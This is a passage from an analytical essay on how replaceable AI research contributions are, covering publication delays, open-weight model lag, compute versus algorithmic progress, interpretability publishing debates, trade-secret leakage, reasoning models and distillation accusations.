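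Cottier also estimated the counterfactual delay directly. He thinks that if OpenAI had not published the relevant papers, it would have taken six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18, for someone else to discover either a model as capable as GPT-3 or the *scaling laws* behind it, which predict how a model improves with more parameters, data and compute. This is one expert's judgement, but unlike the 23-month lag, it is an estimate of the counterfactual delay, and it is far shorter. Surprisingly, it is also slightly shorter than the seven months DeepMind took *with* the papers. This may be partly because the estimate also counts finding the scaling laws, which a group can do by training much smaller models. For GPT-3 itself, six months without any help from OpenAI seems optimistic.

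DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, shows how much a demonstration can help other groups catch up. DeepMind revealed its results at a competition in late 2020 but didn't publish the full method until the following July. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a small academic team nearly reproduced the system within seven months despite having little public information. The team, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, was already among the world's best at the problem. It also knew that a solution existed and roughly what kind of network DeepMind had used, which saved it from spending years on approaches that might have failed. The team would therefore probably have needed much longer than seven months if DeepMind had never entered the competition.

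### How far behind are the followers now?

Today most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use but not download. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines the results of many tests into one index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. Its October 2025 measurement was three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open-weight models took to match scores that frontier models had reached earlier. On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

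The gap is wider for some skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they can see, so the private figure is probably more accurate.

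None of these numbers measures how long the followers would have taken to find the leaders' ideas. A company can match a score by putting more compute into well-known methods. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, a newsletter article, cites the predecessor of Raschka's top open model as an example of a laboratory successfully scaling up known areas such as data and architecture. A company can also use distillation, training its model on the outputs of another, as Anthropic has accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of doing with its Claude models.

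Distillation can give a follower much of a leader's capability without the follower having to discover how the leader produced it. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its own R1, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 94% on a set of maths problems where R1 scored 97%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 29% on a harder maths competition where R1 scored 80%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed to approach frontier performance several-fold, though probably not ten-fold. A four-month lag that depends on distillation could become much longer if the leaders stopped offering their models to the public.

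The gaps can also make ideas look harder to replace than they are, because some followers mainly lack compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Frontier labs with similar resources are often much closer together. In the data behind Epoch AI's index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 when it came out on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 153.7 on 11 December. Each score is uncertain by several points, so they are effectively equal. OpenAI might have brought forward its release in response to Google's, but it could hardly have developed the model in 23 days. If Google had not released Gemini 3 Pro, that level of capability would have arrived about three weeks later. This shows that either company could replace the other as the first to reach a given score, but not that either could have replaced the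 people who wrote the papers both companies had been reading for years.

### What if compute is the scarce input?

If anyone with enough compute can reach the frontier, individual ideas should matter less there. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score $y_i$ on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, corrected it for guessing, and fitted the equation

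$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i.$$

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which spreads out scores near 0 and 100%. On the right, $c_i$ is training compute, $\delta_t$ is the advantage shared by all models of the same period, $\nu_j$ is the advantage of a particular developer, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remainder specific to the individual model.

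Dividing any of these advantages by $\beta_c$ converts it into compute. Ten times more compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, and models from the last period scored 0.69 higher than those from the first at equal compute. Shared progress over around two years was therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by about 7.5 ($10^{0.69/0.79}$). Over the same time, the compute used for the top-scoring model grew about 5,000-fold, from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. In their statistical model, the growth in compute alone would have raised the log-odds by 2.9 from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, more than the actual increase of 2.5.

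Developers do differ in how efficiently they use compute. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times. But some of Microsoft's advantage came from outside the company. It trained its small Phi models partly on text written by OpenAI's models, and the regression counts only the compute Microsoft used for training, not the compute behind OpenAI's models. Even after adjusting for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th.

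The exact shares are somewhat uncertain. The compute figures for large closed models such as GPT-4.5 are outside estimates, although the main result holds without them. Many of the 809 models are variants of the same base models, so there were far fewer than 809 independent training runs. Mertens and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer and which became central to frontier AI just as the data ended.

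If compute does grow this fast, it limits how far a missing idea can set back the field. Suppose an idea makes training $m$ times as efficient, and frontier compute grows by a factor of $g$ a year. Without the idea, developers can reach the same level of capability by using $m$ times as much compute, which they will have after

$$\frac{\ln m}{\ln g} \text{ years}.$$

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. The table applies the formula at that rate.

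| Efficiency gain from the idea | How far the field falls behind without it |
|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 1.5 months |
| 2-fold | 6 months |
| 10-fold | 20 months |
| 77-fold | 3 years |

Even if nobody rediscovered a two-fold improvement for 20 years, the frontier would be only six months behind where it would otherwise have been, a pass-through of 2.5%. This assumes that compute keeps growing at the same pace whether or not the idea arrives. If growth slowed to two-fold a year, missing the same idea would set the frontier back a year, so individual contributions would matter more.

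Scarce compute also makes researchers within a company easier to replace. Epoch AI reports that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. Suppose a company has ten promising ideas but only enough compute to test five. If the researcher behind one of the five leaves, the company can test the sixth idea instead. As with the charity doctor, the company loses the difference in value between the two ideas. A whole company with its own chips is harder to replace in this respect, because few others could afford the same work.

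### Do a few ideas carry most of the progress?

Mertens and colleagues could not measure the value of the transformer because nearly all the models in their data were transformers. Their estimate of the effect of compute therefore includes whatever the design contributed. Gundlach and colleagues measured the transformer's value by training LSTMs and transformers of various sizes and comparing how much compute each needed to predict text equally well.

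The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend gives a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute levels and, for an early style of transformer, 352 at 2023 levels. Most later design changes each saved less than half the compute, and their effects overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains of all the tested changes, including the transformer, gave a factor of 21.7, but the changes together achieved only 7.9 at small scale.

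The other large contribution came from a correction. In 2020 OpenAI researchers had advised developers to put most of any extra compute into making models larger. DeepMind's 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla showed that the amount of training text should grow just as fast. By 2023 this was worth a factor of 3.7, and all the smaller improvements together were worth 2.6. The total is about 3,360. Because the factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms, which gives the transformer

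$$\frac{\ln 352}{\ln 3360} \approx 72\%$$

of the measured progress, and the transformer and Chinchilla together 88%.

These percentages depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3, and a small error in the slope becomes a large error when extrapolated that far. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Anson Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated total progress from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 for better data and other changes that the experiments didn't cover.

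*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) relies heavily on these results. Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, argues that, apart from the transformer and the right settings for it, improvements to the core learning algorithm have added perhaps a factor of ten since 2018. He attributes much of the remaining progress to better data, and to engineering that has to start again with every new generation of chips. As a check, he considers nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 at a 600th of the training cost. He suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better algorithms for 5, engineering for 2.5 and better data for 8. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to show that his account is possible, so they aren't independent evidence for it.

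Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes progress very differently in a 2025 essay that Byrnes quotes. He writes that every frontier company regularly finds many improvements, often about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and occasionally 10-fold, and guesses that they add up to about 4-fold a year. Byrnes thinks this counts some gains twice, such as engineering that only keeps a larger set of chips as busy as the smaller one was. Amodei can see unpublished methods that Byrnes can't, but his figure is also a guess. If Amodei is right about the sizes of these improvements, most contributions are small, and losing a typical one would delay the field by about six weeks.

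If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a few ideas account for most of the efficiency gains, but the people who had them could still be replaceable. The transformer's closest competitors had appeared just a month before it did. Someone else would probably also have made the Chinchilla correction before long. Byrnes suggests that it took until 2022 partly because the mistake cost little until training runs became very large, and partly because finding it required many expensive runs. The incentive to look for the mistake grew as it became more expensive.

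A better argument for irreplaceability is that rivals may not recognise such ideas as important in advance. An idea whose advantage grows with scale can look like a minor improvement, or even a step backwards, in a small experiment, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers without enough compute may miss such ideas. The 2017 paper presented the transformer mainly as a better way to translate. If Google's team had dropped it, a university group that tried the same design on a small model might have found an unremarkable result and moved on.

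## How does publishing a result change its effect on what others do?

GCHQ's secret work on public-key cryptography changed almost nothing outside the agency, whereas Diffie and Hellman's later paper led others to a practical method within a year. Even when someone else would have made the same discovery, a researcher can still make a large difference by deciding what to publish and when.

Publication lets other people build on a result immediately, and it frees anyone still looking for the same thing to work on another problem. Even a bare announcement helps rivals, because they learn that a solution exists and roughly where to look. This helped the academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2. A striking result also attracts people who would otherwise have worked on a different topic.

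It may seem that publishing can't matter more than the counterfactual delay. If a rival would have published the same result in six months, staying silent keeps it from the world for six months at most. But the rival may stay silent too. If other groups have a chance $r$ per year of finding a missing result, and a share $p$ of those who find it publish, the mean wait for a second publication is

$$\frac{1}{rp}.$$

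With $r = 50\%$ and $p = 20\%$, someone else makes the discovery after two years on average, but it takes ten years on average for someone else to publish it. When most groups in a field keep their results private, someone who publishes a discovery is therefore much harder to replace than someone who only makes it.

### What happened when patents came out earlier

The United States used to keep patent applications secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years in 2000. The patent office began publishing applications after 18 months by default, starting with those filed on 29 November 2000. Clancy's figure of 5 to 15% fewer clashes comes from a study of this change by Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020), *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*.

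For each patent $i$, they counted the times $b_i$ that an examiner cited it when rejecting a claim in a later application as old or obvious. They then compared patents filed in the month before the change with patents filed in the month after, using the equation

$$\ln(b_i + 1) = \beta\,\text{Post}_i + f(d_i) + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\text{Post}_i$ is 1 for patents filed under the new rule and 0 for the others, $f(d_i)$ is a trend in the filing date, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remainder. One version gave $\beta = -0.143$. Since $e^{-0.143} \approx 0.867$, that is a fall of about 13%. With European examiners' records the fall was 5 to 10%, and the full range across three research designs was 2.9 to 14.3%.

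Inventors who wanted protection only in the United States could opt out of early publication, and about 15% of them did. Clashes did not fall significantly for the patents of those who opted out, which is good evidence that publication caused the fall for the others.

The fall is smaller than one might expect if publication ended duplicate searches. Applications still stay secret for the first 18 months, so the new rule couldn't prevent clashes with rivals who filed in that time. Avoiding a clash also doesn't always save research, because the duplicate research may already be done when a lawyer reads the published application and leaves out a claim that would fail. Lück and colleagues saw no drop in research spending or in the number of patents.

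Publication also seems to have changed what people worked on. In an article for CEPR, the economists Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu describe their study of the same law. They compared American patents with European patents on the same inventions, which had always been published after 18 months. Later inventors cited the American patents almost 15% more often than before, relative to the European ones, and the first citation came 25% sooner. Overlap fell between very similar patents and rose between dissimilar ones, so inventors were apparently moving away from their closest rivals and borrowing from more distant fields. The firms that the law affected most also increased their research spending, although twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed the law because they expected it to discourage invention.

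### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and published a paper about it. OpenAI worried about misuse, such as mass-produced false news, so at first it released only a version with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own account, explains that the gaps gave it time to study the risks and benefits of each size before releasing the next.

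Other groups could soon have undone OpenAI's decision to withhold its model. The decision held for six months largely because they chose not to. In August OpenAI reported that it had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, but nobody had publicly released a model as large as the one OpenAI was withholding. Hugging Face, which develops language software, explicitly adopted a similar staged approach, as did the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington with their model, Grover.

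Later that month, two master's students at Brown University who had no experience with language models trained and released a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. They adapted Grover's code and followed the method in OpenAI's paper to collect training text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. OpenAI did not answer their request for missing details, but their model still predicted text about as well as the original on most tests.

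The students were copying OpenAI's method, so their success doesn't show how much later the model would have appeared without OpenAI's work. It does show that withholding a model gives little protection once its method is public. OpenAI had already published the research behind the model it withheld, so others could reproduce the model for $50,000.

People disagreed about whether the delay was worth it. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that it slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, since large language models were then the best tools for detecting machine-written text. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which included OpenAI as a member, called the staged release "a useful experiment" because it got researchers to debate when to publish risky work.

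### Holding back the papers on GPT-3 and Gopher

OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper itself, which came out in May 2020. Ben Cottier estimates that the model finished training around October 2019 and that OpenAI could have published four months earlier than it did. DeepMind waited longer with Gopher, which finished training in December 2020. The paper came out a year later, and Cottier thinks it could have been ready nine months sooner. Both companies seem to have waited partly to keep a powerful model from spreading before people understood its potential harms.

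OpenAI also tried to attract little attention to GPT-3 by writing a deliberately dull paper and publishing it without the usual blog post. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 to 2% of their eventual peak for six weeks, then rose sharply in mid-July, when early users posted examples of the model writing working code. Rival laboratories could have learned what they needed from the paper in May, but the demonstrations reached far more people.

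Cottier thinks both delays probably slowed the spread of similar models significantly. His best guess is that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on large language models by six months. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, told him that DeepMind had already begun making its language models larger, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

If rivals were waiting for that push, OpenAI's four-month delay set them back four months. DeepMind had already started, so the delay probably set it back less. One OpenAI employee described the delay as something the company could do about the risks of advanced AI, then added that "it's months, it doesn't really count". The same employee described the strain of waiting when another group might publish first. Cottier suspects that OpenAI may have had more time than it thought, though he isn't confident. Structural biologists overestimate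 their chance of being scooped by a factor of about nine, so AI researchers may well overestimate theirs too.

A company that withholds one item also can't stop others from publishing related work. Cottier calls the result a *diffusion cascade*, in which tools, datasets, smaller models and scattered details in papers gradually supply what the leader withheld. OpenAI never released the software it used to train GPT-3, but Nvidia's engineers worked out how to train models across thousands of chips and published their own code, Megatron-LM. That code was then used for OPT-175B and several other large models. Cottier ranks open-source software as the most important part of the cascade, ahead of the details in research papers.

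### Should researchers publish what they learn about the inside of a model?

A safety researcher may want to share a result with other safety researchers without helping anyone build more capable systems. The best-known argument about this concerns *interpretability*, the study of a model's inner workings. A method that shows why a model gives a certain answer might help researchers detect a deceptive model, but it might also help engineers design better models.

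In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, who work on AI safety, say they think publication is good by default, because alignment is hard and probably needs many people who can criticise and extend each other's work. To identify exceptions, they compare how easily a finding advances alignment with how much it could advance capabilities. A basic insight into how networks represent information is riskier to publish than another example of a known mechanism, which carries very little risk, because the insight could change how people design or train networks.

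For findings that might fail the test, they suggest starting with a small circle of trusted people. A researcher can later post on a specialist forum, put out a preprint or submit to a conference. Each of these reaches more readers, but a smaller share of them care about alignment. They also warn that a few findings have most of the impact, so someone who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

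Their test is sensible, but it leaves out replaceability. If capabilities and alignment researchers would both soon rediscover a finding, withholding it changes little for either group. But if capabilities researchers, who are more numerous, would rediscover it soon and alignment researchers would not, secrecy would mainly hurt the alignment researchers it was supposed to help.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, argued for more secrecy in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He supports the research and guesses that it is not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities. But he expects that if it succeeds well enough to matter for safety, it will produce such insights before it solves the safety problem, so he thinks it should go private before it produces them. He would like researchers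 at different organisations to share results freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He thinks it is much more urgent to stop publishing capabilities research.

One commenter on Soares's essay replied that secrecy does more harm than it seems to if interpretability progresses through tools rather than single insights, because software improves when thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix it. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could then look inside their own models. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, told Hobbhahn and Chan that he wanted a large, open field and cared more about which projects people choose. He thinks that if publishing a result would do harm, the researcher should usually have worked on something else.

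Another critic of secrecy, in a related online debate, said that transparency research had so far had close to zero effect on capabilities, and asked for a single substantial advance that it had decisively influenced. Hobbhahn and Chan mostly agreed. They knew of only two capabilities papers that had interpretability as a core motivation, and both came from the same line of work. But they expected tools that help more with safety to help more with capabilities too, so the lack of harm so far might only mean that the tools were still weak.

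### The Hungry Hungry Hippos test case

The first of those papers was *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), in which Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues introduced a design called H3. They wanted an alternative to the transformer's attention mechanism, which needs four times as much computation for a text twice as long. A *state-space model* instead keeps a running summary of the text processed so far. Its training computation grows roughly as $n \log n$ for a text of $n$ words, rather than $n^2$, so doubling the length slightly more than doubles the computation. But state-space models were worse than transformers at language.

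To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues borrowed an idea from Anthropic's interpretability research, which had found *induction heads*, parts of a transformer that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. They turned this into a small test in which the input is a string of symbols containing a special marker. When the marker appears again, the model has to produce the symbol that came after it the first time. In a second test, *associative recall*, the input is a series of pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by "a", and the correct output is "2".

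| Two-layer model | Induction head test | Associative recall test |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The two older state-space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, couldn't reliably recall a symbol from earlier in the text. H3 has one component that keeps recent symbols and another that stores information over the whole text, and it multiplies their outputs to compare symbols. This solved both tests and also improved performance on real language. A design called Hyena soon built on H3, and the Hyena paper also cited the induction heads work.

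H3 did not replace the transformer, but its line of research continued. *Zoology* (2023) examined recall in efficient models and cites both H3 and the induction heads paper. That year, Dao and Albert Gu introduced Mamba, a more successful state-space model. Developers have since combined Mamba-style layers with attention in released models such as AI21's Jamba and Nvidia's Nemotron-H. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) cites H3 alongside these, and *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) cites another hybrid, Falcon-H1. The claim that interpretability had contributed almost nothing to capabilities was therefore easier to defend in 2023 than it is now.

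Even so, Anthropic's paper probably made only a small difference to when these models arrived. The H3 team took a diagnostic test from it rather than a design, and associative recall, an established test, already exposed some of the same weakness. Christopher Ré, who co-wrote the H3 paper, had been working on state-space models with Gu since at least 2021, and the team already knew that their models did worse than attention. Without the induction heads paper, they would probably have found the problem some months later, though that is a guess.

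The benefits for safety have also been modest. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that the field has so far produced few tools that make the most advanced systems safer in practice. Applying Hobbhahn and Chan's test to the record up to that point therefore means comparing a small benefit with a small downside. That record can't settle what to do with a much more powerful finding.

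### Publishing the evidence but not the recipe

Recent proposals offer options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) sets out four levels of disclosure, which let researchers show the evidence for a claim while withholding prompts, model weights or attack details that would help someone misuse a system. Its requirements would be light for exploratory work and strictest for claims that inform decisions about releasing or regulating a model.

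*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes a similar rule for one of the field's largest conferences. If releasing test materials would be dangerous, authors would have to give them to selected reviewers under controlled conditions and claim less in the paper. The paper proposes this because outsiders often can't check the claims in AI companies' safety frameworks. Twelve leading companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and many use the claims in them to justify releasing models.

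These are suggestions, not descriptions of what companies do, and some researchers expect companies to share less. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release.

Redaction also leaves the announcement in place. A reader who learns that an attack works, or that a kind of model can do a task, knows what to look for even without the prompts or weights. The Brown students rebuilt GPT-2 with little more than that knowledge and a description of the method. Removing details should therefore hinder people who can only follow instructions more than it hinders a capable rival.

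## What does secrecy at AI companies do to the time before rivals catch up?

AI companies often sell access to a model while keeping secret how they made it. A rival can get hold of the secret in three ways. It can make the same discovery itself, hear about it through gossip or a new employee, or work it out from the product. If each of these has a small chance of succeeding in any given month, the combined chance is roughly their sum,

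$$r = r_{\text{discovery}} + r_{\text{leak}} + r_{\text{product}},$$

and the mean wait is $1/r$ months.

Suppose the three rates are 4%, 6% and 10% a month. The rival catches up after five months on average, and there is only a one in five chance that it does so by making the discovery itself. If the leading company had never made the discovery, there would have been nothing to leak and no product to study, so the rival would have needed 25 months on average, at the 4% rate for independent discovery. The matching lag is a fifth of this counterfactual delay, and the leader can lengthen the lag by closing off some of the routes.

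| What the rival can use | Combined monthly rate | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| Its own research, leaks and the product | 20% | 5 months |
| Its own research and leaks | 10% | 10 months |
| Only its own research | 4% | 25 months |

If the leader had published the method, its rival could have started using it at once. Secrecy therefore extends the leader's advantage, but rivals have to use researchers' time and compute to rediscover the method.

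Secrecy also hides multiples, the discoveries that more than one group makes independently. Suppose nothing leaks from the leader, and each of four rivals has a 4% chance per month of making the same discovery. The chance that at least one of them succeeds within a year is $1 - 0.96^{48}$, or 86%. If any rival that succeeds also keeps quiet, it will look as if only the leader made the discovery, and the leader's staff may believe for years that nobody else could have made it.

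### How fast do companies' secrets leak?

The economist Edwin Mansfield published the first systematic figures on how quickly rivals learn a firm's secrets in 1985, using data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new one worked within about a year. If a leak is equally likely in every month, an average of a year means about an 8% chance of a leak each month. That rate probably includes some of what rivals learned by studying the product, as well as what they learned from people talking.

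Citations suggest that knowledge spreads much more slowly. In *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, the most common lag before one firm's papers cited another's was 3.3 years, and the equivalent lag for technology was 4.8 years. But a firm can cite a discovery only once it has done and published work of its own, so it must have learned of the discovery well before then. Mansfield's figure is more relevant to a competitor deciding what to try next.

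Much of this leakage comes from engineers helping each other. Von Hippel (1988) explains in *The Sources of Innovation* that the know-how engineers need is often too specialised for anyone to have published it, and developing it in-house is slow and expensive. The people most likely to have it work for competitors with similar products, so engineers ask them.

The same thing happens in AI. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, written by Buck and Anders at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that some AI companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors. Buck often hears about one company from friends at another.

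Researchers also take what they know with them when they change jobs. Epoch AI notes that they move from companies with a lot of compute to companies with less, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, and also the other way. The richer companies pay more, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Leading companies may therefore learn as much about their followers through hiring as the followers learn about them.

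In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that employees who left for OpenAI had taken confidential information, including source code related to xAI's chatbot, Grok. A federal judge dismissed the case for good in June 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026), the judge found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced an engineer, Xuechen Li, to misappropriate trade secrets, or that Li disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him.

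The ruling is weak evidence of how often secrets leak, because a company suing over trade secrets has to identify a particular secret and connect the rival to its theft. A researcher who remembers which expensive experiments failed can save a new employer months of work without copying any files.

### Reasoning models

The method behind reasoning models is probably the best-documented secret in recent AI. These models write out a long *chain of thought* before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, which makes the chains of thought that led to correct answers more likely.

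News of an OpenAI project called Q* came out in November 2023. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning, but it withheld the method and showed users only summaries of the model's reasoning. Buck and Anders count the ten months between the news and the release as time OpenAI kept the advance secret.

Rivals then caught up quickly. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, about four months after o1, according to Live Science's *Chinese researchers just built an open-source rival to ChatGPT in 2 months*. Moonshot released its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, the same month. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that in DeepSeek's tests, R1 beat o1 on five of eleven benchmarks and scored 65.9% to o1's 63.4% on a frequently updated set of programming problems. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much training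 compute as o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

The timing suggests that o1's release helped rivals catch up. If R1 and Kimi k1.5 had each been equally likely to appear at any time in the fourteen months after November 2023, both would have appeared in the last four months, after o1's release, only about 8% of the time. Epoch AI compares this effect to the four-minute mile. Once one laboratory has shown that something can be done, others put far more effort into doing it. OpenAI had also revealed roughly where to look by saying that it trained o1 with reinforcement learning.

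But DeepSeek had already published GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1, in a paper on mathematics in February 2024, seven months before o1. With GRPO, a model answers the same problem several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. Language models were also improving throughout 2024, and reinforcement learning works better on a model that already gets some hard problems right. The chance of independent discovery may therefore have been rising anyway, which would make the 8% misleading.

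DeepSeek probably had most of what it needed to build a reasoning model and learned from o1 that the approach was worth pursuing. Without OpenAI, reasoning models of this quality would probably have taken longer than four months to appear, but it is hard to believe they would have taken many years. About a year seems reasonable, though nobody has good evidence for a particular figure. Buck and Anders have heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the method. If so, OpenAI overestimated how replaceable its idea was.

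Some rivals caught up more slowly than DeepSeek. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, looks at each company's scores on Epoch AI's capability index. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggests that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that Anthropic adopted it about a year after OpenAI.

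Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help write code. The data are too noisy to settle the question, but if nostalgebraist is right, one company took four months to match the same secret and another took more than a year. Those times may measure different achievements, though, because releasing one good reasoning model is easier than applying the method throughout a company's work.

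### Did the followers copy the outputs?

A rival can also train on a product's outputs without learning the secret. In January 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but Fortune (2025) reported that he gave no details.

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) officially accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models and wrote that DeepSeek did so to train R1 and an earlier model, V3. But at least eight of the twelve American models they list as DeepSeek's sources, including GPT-5 and all four Claude models, came out after R1's release in January 2025, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are also on the list, were available in time but were not reasoning models.

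Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that he couldn't be completely sure DeepSeek hadn't trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, but he thinks it probably didn't need to, because other labs have since got very good results with reinforcement learning alone. Those results are a better test than trying to establish what DeepSeek did, because they show that the published recipe works without OpenAI's data. They don't show that DeepSeek would have tried the recipe so soon without seeing o1.

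The evidence of distillation is stronger for later models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to a US House committee the same month, according to Just Security. In September, Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reported a similar accusation by OpenAI against Moonshot. The three agencies say Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

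The quantities of text involved are large enough to matter. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much of the Chinese industry's progress depends on distillation.

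The American companies have a commercial interest in these complaints. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes a Chinese expert who calls distillation a common industry technique and accuses Anthropic of trying to hold back competitors. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and legitimate when a company distils its own models. The two sides disagree about whether a company may distil a competitor's models.

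A leading company can also make distillation harder. The agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their models' responses to accounts they suspect of distillation, which would make the responses less useful for training.

### How much are the leading companies hiding now?

Buck and Anders think AI companies have little "secret sauce", meaning private techniques that give them a lasting advantage. They point out that open-weight models are not far behind, despite having less compute and worse data. Mertens and colleagues also found that compute explained most of the differences at the frontier, though their data end in March 2025.

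Buck guessed that joining a frontier lab would give him as much useful information for AI safety as learning now everything he would otherwise hear over the next 2.5 months. The company staff he asked gave similar answers.

Buck already hears a great deal of gossip, and he was asking what would help with safety, so this is not an estimate of how long a rival would take to find a company's secrets. He thinks the most valuable private information is about how companies train their models to behave well, and he ranks algorithms last. A competitor would care far more about details that make training cheaper, even if a safety researcher would learn nothing new from them.

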